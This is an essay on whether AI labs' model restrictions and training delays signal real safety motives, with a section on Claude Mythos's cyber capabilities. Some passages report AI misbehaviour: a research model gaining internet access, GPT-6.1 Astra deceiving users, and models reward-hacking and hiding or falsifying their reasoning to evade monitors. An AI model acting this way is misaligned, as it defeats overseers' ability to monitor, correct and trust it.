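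Anthropic's most serious political fight is with the Pentagon. In February 2026 Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after it refused to allow uses including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a district court largely sided with the company, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September an appeals court upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, Nolan reports. The company warned investors that the dispute might also lead customers to demand extra protection in their contracts.

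The Pentagon objected to limits on how it could use models it had already bought, and Anthropic traces much of the wider hostility to its public positions, so none of this began because Anthropic withheld a model. The effects of restricting models and of lobbying for regulation may be hard to separate, since Anthropic does both for much the same reasons. But a lab that quietly delayed a release might avoid most of the political damage.

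### The promise to pause

Anthropic once committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. This commitment, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy from September 2023, allowed an exception for extreme emergencies but not for ordinary commercial competition.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in the February 2026 version. It now separates the steps it will take alone from those it recommends to the whole industry. It still promises to delay development in some cases, mainly when its leaders believe both that the company is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

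Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It also said that governments had been slow to act, that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

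The new condition makes economic sense. A lab with a five-month lead can wait six weeks and still launch first, while a lab that is already behind would fall further behind. But the condition also means that the promise applies mainly when Anthropic has little to lose by keeping it, and Anthropic's leaders judge whether the company is ahead. The old promise was much stronger as written, but if Anthropic would have broken it under pressure, replacing it with a weaker one was at least more honest.

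On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The delay, of at least six weeks, is probably the one the company had disclosed to investors. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Amodei wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said that no specific incident had prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects from the teams that make its models more capable.

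Delaying training can cost a lab more than delaying a finished model, because every later model built on the delayed one may also come out late. Anthropic can use the chips for other work in the meantime. Amodei said the delay could continue if safety and security hadn't improved enough by January. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company also urged federal pauses in AI training, which would spread the cost to its rivals.

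In October Mowshowitz read the S-1 as showing that Anthropic wouldn't slow the frontier by itself. The November delay is some evidence against this, because it didn't depend on any other lab joining. But the delay was only six weeks, and Anthropic announced it 11 days after its shares began trading.

### OpenAI's shelved model and training pause

OpenAI also made two costly decisions in September 2026. On the 20th it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. On the 28th, during the pause, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in tests of whether it deceived users and stayed within their instructions. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October.

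Neither decision took anything off the market. GPT-6 Astra had launched 17 days before the pause and was selling well, so OpenAI lost only the extra revenue from an upgrade when it shelved GPT-6.1. It had planned that upgrade for October and launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer. OpenAI also kept GPT-6.1's base model, the most expensive part to replace. It would have lost far more by withholding GPT-6 Astra, because customers would have had only older models to buy.

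OpenAI lost 11 days of work on its strongest models during the pause. It had already announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August, so it lost nearly a month of some kinds of frontier research in one autumn. The company hasn't put a dollar figure on the loss. Customers kept paying throughout, and OpenAI could have used the chips meant for training the next model to serve them or run smaller experiments.

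The rules OpenAI adopted afterwards may delay its releases more in the long run than the one-time 11-day pause did. In a November post on managing frontier risk, OpenAI said that it now runs frontier training without live internet access, and that a model must pass a review before staff can use it and before the company releases it. It also said these stricter requirements were slowing releases. If OpenAI released four models a year, a review that added two weeks to each would add eight weeks of delay a year.

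OpenAI had an advantage over Anthropic that autumn because it could shelve a model without having to explain the decision to prospective shareholders weeks before a share sale. Altman had confirmed on 12 September that the company wouldn't go public in 2026, because concerns about AI safety made it a bad time for a listing.

### The government order of June 2026

On Friday 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Anthropic opposed the order, so the withdrawal wasn't voluntary.

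Roytburg cites reports that the order followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had taken their findings about Fable to the White House. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, so it seems unlikely that it meant to sabotage the company. It may simply have been alarmed, and some reports suggest it told Anthropic first. But Amazon also sells competing models, and David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, thought it would often see Anthropic as an enemy.

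Anthropic called the flaws minor and said rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities without any trick. Dozens of security executives agreed in an open letter that finding such vulnerabilities was a normal ability for any model designed to write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, said taking the models offline hurt defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the order.

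Anthropic got its models back. By mid-September businesses were spending money on Fable again, and in October the company listed a possible return of the Commerce Department's export controls among its risks, Stanciuc reports. That makes sense only if the department had lifted them.

The direct loss of sales was probably modest. Anthropic's products together were bringing in about $130 million a day in May, but Fable had been on sale for only three days, and customers could go back to Opus. The damage to customers' confidence may have been worse. A bank that had started building software on Fable learned that the model could disappear overnight, and Linthicum thought foreign customers might turn to models from their own countries.

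A general release led to this dispute. If Anthropic had kept Fable back, Amazon's researchers would have had nothing to show the White House. Linthicum also expected OpenAI to hesitate before shipping its next model, because a similar order could cost it billions of dollars. A lab that fears such an order should subtract the expected loss from what it hopes to earn by releasing. If a release would bring in an extra $1 billion but carries a 10 percent chance of an order costing $3 billion, its expected value is $700 million, so holding the model back costs less than the forecast $1 billion in sales.

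### Models that may never go on sale

The staff doubts about releasing the strongest models, which Liu relayed in Chinese, also appear in an Axios story of 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The story draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

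They doubt that the models can be controlled. In reinforcement learning, a more capable model gets better at cheating to earn its reward. Developers try to catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it. One researcher feared that models smarter than people would be able to trick them.

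Some feared that profit would take priority, and several told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people can't show how common these views are among thousands of staff. But some of the sources work with models that outsiders can't examine, so their concern deserves more weight than that of someone who has used only the public versions.

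OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's new safety requirements, which could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us." Both companies had already accepted some delay, which gave these assurances some credibility. But neither spokesperson committed their company to withholding a particular model if a rival began selling an equally good one.

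A lab that withheld these models permanently would give up a great deal. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years, and many companies would pay for a model that can do that. The lab would still have to pay for training with money from older models, which rivals would eventually match.

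A lab that holds a model back could recover some of the lost income by selling the model's work instead of access to the model. Mills describes a proposal to keep frontier models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. For example, a drug company might pay for a list of promising molecules without being able to query the model. The lab would lose the uses its customers might have discovered, and it would still have to control the model on its own computers.

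## What does holding back reveal about a lab's motives, and do the motives matter?

Outsiders learn something about the people who run a lab when it loses money by holding a model back. They learn much less when holding back is profitable, because a lab that cared only about profit would have done the same.

A costly signal is an action that shows what somebody is like because a different kind of person would find it too difficult or expensive. According to *A. Michael Spence*, a profile on the Nobel Prize website, economists have used the idea to explain why employers care about degrees and why companies pay dividends, which may show investors that a company is profitable.

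### Workers and degrees

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence asked how an employer can recognise good workers before hiring them. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. The employer can't tell them apart but can see how much education they have, which in this example doesn't make them more productive. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and the more productive workers half as much.

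Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studied would earn 2, spend 1.5 and keep 0.5, so they are better off not studying and earning 1. A more productive worker spends only 0.75 and keeps 1.25, so they are better off studying. The employer turns out to be right about how productive each worker is and has no reason to change the rule. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would work. Everybody would study if it were below 1, and nobody would if it were above 2.

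A degree can be useful to an employer even if the student learned nothing useful, but only if it is harder for less productive workers to get. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice about getting one, and employers couldn't use it to tell workers apart.

Spence adds in a footnote that the calculation should include education's other benefits, such as enjoyment or status. Suppose college is fun, and meeting the requirement of 1.5 units is worth an extra 0.6 to every worker. A less productive worker then nets 1.1 by studying, compared with 1 by not studying, so both groups study and the employer can't tell them apart. The employer would have to require more than 1.6 units to separate them again.

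A lab that restricts a model gives up some sales, but it may also save chips, make it harder for others to distill the model, and attract press coverage. To judge the lab's motives, an outsider has to subtract those benefits from the lost sales and ask whether a purely commercial lab would have accepted the remaining loss. A careful lab will accept a larger loss than a purely commercial one, because it also values preventing harm.

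Workers in Spence's model study because it raises their wages, and employers learn about them from that choice whether or not the workers mean it as a signal. Likewise, Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview would still be evidence about the company even if Anthropic didn't mean to prove anything by it.

Spence wrote about people who look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI labs, by contrast, release models several times a year, so a lab that exaggerates one danger may find that nobody believes its next warning. That risk gives some weight even to statements that are easy to make, as long as outsiders can eventually find out whether they were true.

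### Claude and ChatGPT

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, published in 2023 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Their definition differs slightly from Spence's. They call a statement or action a costly signal if backing down would harm the sender's political standing, reputation or finances.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, explains that people can't credibly reveal what only they know if their listeners can see a reason for them to lie. Plain assurances have this problem. CSET's study describes four ways to make an assurance more believable. The last column of the table adds cases from the labs that seem to fit.

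| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example for AI | Case from the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | On breaking a public promise | A public commitment to test models | Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building test facilities | OpenAI's 11-day training pause |
| Installment costs | Later, as the commitment continues | Regular checks on AI systems | Anthropic's delay of the first Claude |
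| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to earn the money back | Work on models that people can interpret more easily | Anthropic's free credits for Glasswing |

A public promise constrains a lab only if breaking it would harm the lab. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and its annualised revenue more than doubled by May. Some people probably trusted the company less, but customers didn't punish it much.

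CSET's study uses the first Claude as its main example of a company backing its words with a sacrifice. Anthropic held the chatbot back until another company had released one about as capable. The study classes the lost revenue as an installment cost, and interprets the delay as an attempt to encourage responsible habits in the industry rather than to win a larger market later.

They contrasted this with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, and many of its customers were already using the underlying model, GPT-3.5. But the chatbot's success alarmed other technology companies, and Google created a "green lane" to speed up its internal product reviews. Four months later OpenAI published a detailed system card about the risks of GPT-4. Researchers liked it, but in the study's view the ChatGPT launch had overshadowed it as a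 sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety.

Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Sam Altman objected to the paper. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a New Yorker report that he set board members against one another to force her out. The board dismissed him in November 2023, and he returned within five days. Toner declined to detail the reasons for his dismissal, though The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was to strengthen OpenAI* counts the quarrel over the paper among the main ones from her point of view. She later resigned. An OpenAI director had little to gain by praising Anthropic at OpenAI's expense, so her criticism is more credible than it would have been from an Anthropic executive.

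Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is good evidence about its motives, but weaker evidence than it seems in hindsight. How much a delay reveals depends on how much the lab expected to lose by waiting. OpenAI had expected little from ChatGPT, so before November 2022 a purely commercial lab might also have seen no hurry to sell a chatbot. The delay became expensive once ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted one. Anthropic also did not keep waiting for others to go first. In 2024 it released Claude 3, which it believed was noticeably ahead of anything else on the market, and it said it had no policy against releasing such a model.

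### How far should a restriction change your mind?

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 labs each have a model that would be dangerous to release. Fifty are careful and 50 are purely commercial, so before a lab decides, there is a 50 percent chance that it is careful. Careful labs restrict a dangerous model 90 percent of the time. Commercial labs restrict it 80 percent of the time when restricting is profitable and 10 percent of the time when restricting is expensive.

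| | Restriction is profitable | Restriction is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Careful labs that restrict | 45 | 45 |
| Commercial labs that restrict | 40 | 5 |
| Chance that a lab is careful if it restricts | 45 in 85, or 53% | 45 in 50, or 90% |
| Chance that a lab is careful if it releases | 5 in 15, or 33% | 5 in 50, or 10% |

A profitable restriction raises the estimated probability that a lab is careful by only three points, from 50 percent to 53. Careful labs hold back just as often whether or not it is profitable, but an outsider learns less from a profitable restriction because many more commercial labs hold back in that case too.

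Repeated profitable restrictions also reveal little about a lab's motives. If a lab restricts five models in a row when doing so is profitable, and each decision is a separate test of its character, the estimate rises to 64 percent. One expensive restriction raises it to 90 percent. Releasing a model reveals more than a profitable restriction does, since a release lowers the estimate to 33 percent even when restriction is profitable.

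Real decisions fall between the two columns. The restriction of Mythos Preview was probably close to the profitable column, because Anthropic was short of chips and faced a risk of distillation. But the company also turned away customers who would have paid full price, which a commercial lab with spare chips would have been less likely to do. So the estimate should rise somewhat above 53 percent.

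OpenAI gave up an upgrade when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but businesses don't want a model that deceives them, so a commercial lab might well have shelved it too. If 60 percent of commercial labs would have shelved it, the estimate rises to 60 percent. Anthropic had less to gain commercially when it postponed its next training run in November, although protecting a model's weights from thieves also makes commercial sense. If 30 percent of commercial labs would have accepted that delay, the estimate rises to 75 percent. These percentages are guesses, and someone who knows the companies better might reasonably choose others. The most important guess is how a lab with no interest in safety would have acted.

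That guess also has to change with time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists some reasons why a company's display of good conduct can mislead. It may be easy to fake, its meaning may depend on context, and that meaning may shift as companies respond to perverse incentives. A lab could easily announce a dangerous model that doesn't exist, but faking Mythos would have been hard because dozens of organisations were using it. Context matters more here, since a lab that withholds a model during a chip shortage gives up less than one with idle chips. Vetted access has also become an ordinary way to sell specialised models, so a commercial lab is more likely to restrict one now than in 2022, and the same decision should impress people less.

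### Is the model dangerous?

The example with 100 labs assumes that every model is dangerous, so its results can't show whether a particular model is. A lab may benefit when people believe its model is dangerous, just as a locksmith earns money when you believe your lock is broken. That motive is a reason to check the claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

People who doubt a lab's motives often go on to doubt its facts. Rejecting a claim because of its source is known as the genetic fallacy. Anthropic's profit from Mythos' reputation makes that mistake tempting here, but it has no bearing on whether an attacker can crash a machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Nor should readers dismiss OpenAI's claim that Anthropic was short of chips, which was correct even though it came from a rival.

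A speaker's interests matter when nobody else can check the claim. Suppose you think there is a 30 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. If it is, its developer would say so 90 percent of the time. If it isn't, the developer would still call it dangerous 60 percent of the time, because the announcement brings publicity. Hearing the announcement would then raise your estimate to 39 percent. The developer's bias makes the announcement weak evidence of danger, but some cynics are wrong to treat it as evidence of safety.

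If a government laboratory then runs a test that is right 90 percent of the time and finds the model dangerous, your estimate of the probability that it is dangerous should rise to 85 percent. If you had ignored the developer completely, your estimate would have risen to 79 percent. An independent test therefore makes the developer's sincerity nearly irrelevant to judging whether the model is dangerous.

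Labs can't always publish what outsiders would need for such a check. CSET notes that openness makes a signal believable but can conflict with privacy and security. Publishing an exploit would prove that a flaw is serious, but it would also help attackers, so for a while outsiders have to trust the developer, or the few people allowed to see the evidence, on some claims.

### Safety as a pretext

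Anthropic's harshest critics think it uses safety to disguise a commercial strategy. According to the newsletter Universe of AI, OpenAI's chief revenue officer told employees in a leaked memo that Anthropic relied on fear, restricted access and the belief that "a small group of elites" should control AI. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, but the argument doesn't depend on OpenAI's credibility.

In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson puts the cynics' case by asking why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos is so dangerous, and why it then fought a government that was doing exactly what the company claims to want. Anthropic can answer that Fable had safeguards, but a week before the launch it had written that no developer it knew of had good enough safeguards.

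The people involved had also seen the publicity that a dangerous model attracts. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Dario Amodei led the team that built GPT-2, and Jack Clark's policy team decided to withhold it. Both were at Anthropic when it announced Mythos. But they would also have remembered the ridicule from researchers, which could have discouraged them from withholding a model again.

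The same suspicion applies to OpenAI. A commenter on the forum post *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech* thought Altman behaved like someone who plays up the risk of extinction to attract money, then plays it down once that is more profitable. The commenter doubted that most people in the industry were doing this. But even if many researchers are sincere, a few executives could still be exploiting their fears.

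The cynical view explains why so many safety measures happened to suit the companies that adopted them, but it is poor at explaining decisions that hurt those companies. Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon, a large customer, certain military uses and ended up in court with it. A cynic can call that advertising too, but if every loss counts as advertising, nothing a lab could do would count as evidence against the view.

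### Safety as the reason

A kinder view is that Anthropic restricted Mythos because it was dangerous, and the money came afterward. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* points out that the model's system card was 244 pages long, even though the company never planned to sell the model to the public. A company that only wanted a sales advantage could have written a much shorter document.

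A lab that restricts a powerful model for good reasons will usually still find some customers willing to pay for it, because the abilities that justify the restriction almost always make the model valuable too. Drug companies earn money from prescription-only medicines, and few people conclude from this that the prescription requirement is a fraud. Anthropic can also argue that it needs revenue to stay among the leading labs and to build the models it needs for useful safety research.

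The history supports this view better than cynics usually allow. Scott Alexander pointed out that Amodei was talking about the danger of advanced AI years before he had a product. Spence distinguishes signals, which people can change, from indices, such as age, which they can't. Amodei's statements from 2013 are a little like an index, because he can't change them now, even if he might choose his words today with a share price in mind.

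Someone can start with good intentions and change, and sincerity in 2013 is weak evidence of how carefully a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars examines its own reasons in 2026. Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable's help with AI research is an awkward case because it obstructed careful rivals as much as careless ones.

### When belief and business agree

In Stratechery, Thompson argues that Anthropic's safety justifications are both sincere and self-interested. They work, he says, because to the company "they aren't justifications". In his account, Anthropic's leaders believe they understand the danger better than anyone else. They therefore conclude that Anthropic should be at the frontier, that it should have the last word on how people use its models, and that competitors should get less help, all of which is also good for its business.

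He compares Anthropic with OpenAI, which he thinks lost its lead partly because it was divided internally. OpenAI had been a research lab until ChatGPT's success suddenly made it a consumer company. Many talented people left, often for Anthropic, which could offer researchers a chance to build something enormously powerful and to be the responsible people in charge of it. The same story attracts staff, guides policy and sells products, so Anthropic wastes little energy arguing about its purpose.

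Thompson also draws a comparison with Apple, which he says has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, "and often they were." But nobody has to buy a smartphone. He worries about people with the same confidence building systems that could rival the power of states, because people who are sure of their good intentions can justify a great deal. He concludes, "I respect this alignment, and I fear it."

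He also predicts that Anthropic will steer customers towards its own products, restrict the direct access that other software companies use to build theirs, and explain both changes as safety measures. Even if that happens, it won't prove his theory, because a cynical Anthropic would do the same.

Thompson's account fits the evidence better than the idea that Anthropic is lying, because it can explain both the profitable decisions and some of the painful ones. It also fits the ordinary experience that people rarely notice when they are reasoning towards a conclusion that benefits them financially. A company that hires believers will have fewer sceptics to point this out.

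He overstates how closely Anthropic's beliefs match its business interests. He calls it a beautiful coincidence that every policy change is great for business, but the 30-day data rule annoyed customers, and the quarrel with the Pentagon gave others a reason to hesitate. He also goes too far when he infers from Anthropic's refusal to help competitors that it wants power over "everything and everyone", since most companies refuse to help competitors. Some Anthropic employees also doubt that it can safely release its unreleased models, so the company is less united than he suggests.

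If Thompson is roughly right, a sincere lab can still make mistakes that all favour itself, so Anthropic's sincerity wouldn't be enough reason to trust its judgement.

### Kant's shopkeeper

University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty* includes a 1785 passage by the philosopher Immanuel Kant about a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even inexperienced customers who would be easy to cheat. Kant thought the shopkeeper did the right thing, but that this didn't show he acted from duty, because honesty was also to his advantage in a busy market.

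A lab's motive matters very little for judging a single restriction. We can tell whether a shopkeeper overcharged a child by checking the bill, without knowing his motives. Similarly, if restricting Mythos kept criminals from hacking into hospitals, the hospitals were just as safe whether Anthropic did it for their sake or for its shareholders'.

Kant was interested in how much moral credit the shopkeeper deserves. As the University of Notre Dame explains his view, people with mixed motives earn credit to the extent that duty moved them. This is hard to apply to one person and harder to apply to a lab, where safety researchers, sales staff and lawyers may all support the same restriction for different reasons, so Anthropic may have no single motive. It is more useful to ask what would have changed the decision. If Anthropic would have released Mythos as soon as restricting it became expensive,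 the decision depended on profit, whatever its employees felt.

Kant's other example comes close to a costly signal. A kind man enjoys helping people until his own grief destroys his sympathy for them. If he keeps helping after the pleasure has gone, he must be acting from duty, so an observer learns most about him when helping stops being rewarding.

That is also when motive starts to matter to everyone else. In the preface to the same book, which Lumen Learning reproduces, Kant writes that without the moral motive, good conduct is "only very contingent and uncertain". The prudent shopkeeper is honest while the shop is busy, but a stranger who comes in alone late at night and will never return has more reason to care why the shopkeeper is honest.

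The earlier figures give a sense of how much more we can learn from an expensive restriction than from a profitable one. Suppose that a lab's next model is dangerous and that restricting it will be expensive. Someone who has seen the lab make one profitable restriction, and thinks there is a 53 percent chance that it is careful, should put the chance that it will restrict the new model at 52 percent. Someone who has seen it make an expensive restriction instead should put that chance at 82 percent. The two restrictions may have protected the public equally well at the time, but a government that relied on a lab to hold back again after seeing only the profitable one would have about an even chance of being right.

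Anthropic's February 2026 policy change gives some idea of how it would act under competitive pressure. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) interprets the new rules as essentially allowing the company to release a model it considers dangerous once a competitor has released one with similar risks. It adds that Anthropic stressed safety while it was far behind the leading labs and loosened its limits once it was competing with them directly.

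Cynics will see that policy as proof of insincerity, but a sincere lab could adopt it too. If criminals can already buy a rival's equally dangerous model, a lab that withholds its own protects few people and the decision costs it a lot. Anthropic also held back the first Claude only until someone else had released a comparable chatbot. Its restraint will probably weaken when a competitor moves first, and we can predict this without knowing Amodei's motives.

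Motive matters more when the rules leave room for judgement, such as over whether a risk is significant or a lab's filters are good enough. A careful lab that sees a conflict between safety and profit is more likely to accept the loss. But if Thompson is right about how belief and interest blend, staff at that lab who badly want to launch may assess the filters and honestly see no conflict.

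## Did the restricted release of Claude Mythos make software safer?

After the launch, the companies that had Claude Mythos Preview disclosed far more flaws in their own software than before, and they fixed reported flaws about as quickly. But attackers exploited roughly as many flaws in those companies' products as they had before the launch. Removing flaws should eventually make software harder to attack, so it may be too early to see the benefit.

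### How good was Mythos at breaking in?

Keeping a model from criminals only helps if it is more dangerous than the models they can already get. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model on capture-the-flag exercises, in which it had to break into a deliberately weak system and read a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

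AISI also built a mock company network that requires 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a person. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody was defending the network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos would get into a well-defended company.

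AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the same network in six of ten attempts, up from three for the first version, and became the first model to finish a second simulation. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the first version's result on the first network. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos.

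The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared a Chinese open-weight model with Mythos. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores for two hacking tests. CAISI turned off the outer filters on the American models, and the public versions, which have those filters, would do worse.

| Model | Who could get it | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
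| Claude Mythos Preview | Vetted organisations | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anyone | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, by download | 21.4 | 39.3 |

ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful attack it can. It scores points for each stage it reaches, from crashing V8 to running arbitrary code. Mythos' lead of 16.5 points is far too large to be luck. On CTF-Archive, a set of 285 capture-the-flag problems, each score has a standard error of nearly three points, so GPT-5.5's lead could easily be due to chance.

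Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at an early version of Mythos or at tests too easy to separate them.

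Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent that much on running them.

Defenders can often fix a flaw once they find it, without the working exploit that a criminal needs. The tests therefore support Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from the public better than they support the idea that defenders needed Mythos in particular.

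### False alarms and small models

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complained that Anthropic had announced Mythos' discoveries without the model's false-positive rate (how often it reports a flaw that isn't there). The rate matters because people have to check the reports. If each report takes an hour to check, a team spends just over an hour per real flaw when 90 out of 100 reports are real, but about 11 hours when 90 out of 1,000 are. In the second case, the team might do better to ignore the model.

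Anthropic gave a partial answer in May. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of the flaws in open-source software that Mythos rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that 90.6 percent were real, though only 62.4 percent deserved a high or critical rating. Finding 90.6 percent to be real is a good result, but it covers only flaws Mythos rated as serious, and Anthropic gave no comparable figure for an older model. Cloudflare, an internet company that took part in Glasswing, thought Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

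Aisle, a security start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding one. In a program with 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, a small model that always spots the flawed function but also flags 5 percent of the sound ones would produce about 500 false alarms. Mythos could test each suspected flaw by trying to write an exploit for it, and discard those it couldn't exploit. Epoch thinks Mythos' advantage in finding flaws lies mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

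Aisle has better evidence than the small models provide. According to VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, Aisle found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the flaw. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, also gained little from Mythos. They received five reports from it, only one of which described a real vulnerability, and that one was minor. Their lead developer saw "no evidence" that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. But the maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over their code, and most software has been checked much less.

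Critics had accused Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, of being too alarmist about Claude Mythos. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put his own view at "50/50". The test results on exploits support Anthropic's position more strongly than that.

### What Anthropic has counted

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible flaws. One of these, in the encryption library wolfSSL, would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website.

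Far fewer of the open-source flaws have been fixed. On 22 May, Anthropic's public dashboard, quoted in Openwall (2026), listed 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 known patches. Anthropic (2026) says that by 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without a known patch tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

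Some of these reports may not need a patch, because a maintainer can decide that a report is wrong or that somebody has already fixed the problem. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says that the count includes only patches that arrived after its report. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. In May, it could point out that most of its reports were less than 90 days old, the usual time allowed for a fix. By November, those reports were all more than 90 days old, so their age no longer explained the missing patches.

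The main shortage is of people to write and review patches. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it committed $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners can use the credits to write patches as well as to find flaws, but a volunteer still has to review each patch and take responsibility for it.

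Companies that own their code can patch it faster. In three weeks, Claude Security customers used Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is over three times as many patches as Anthropic's open-source reports had produced by November, though Anthropic didn't say how serious the vulnerabilities were. A weaker model can therefore do a lot of good when the people using it can approve the fixes.

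Security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that there was "something fishy about the data". He objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but doing so makes its totals hard to check.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) tried to check the dashboard's figures nearly five months after the launch. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells competing expertise in judging flaws. He compared the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger showed 202. Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice, which might account for some of the gap.

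Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent of the same findings. Anthropic's count of serious flaws in open-source software would probably fall by nearly half if it used maintainers' ratings.

He was less persuasive when he doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4 percent of the findings it had checked were real. He noted that the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones. But 247 is 9 percent of the ledger's 2,736 findings, close to the 8.6 percent expected from Anthropic's claim. The claim will look worse if maintainers reject many of the findings they haven't yet answered.

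### The firms with access and the firms without

Anthropic's totals can't show how many flaws its partners would have found without Mythos. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London estimated this by comparing firms that had Mythos with firms that couldn't get it. He studied the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, and mainly compared them with 267 Chinese firms, because Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies from all its models. Adding Russian firms, which published only ten flaws in the period, made no difference to the results.

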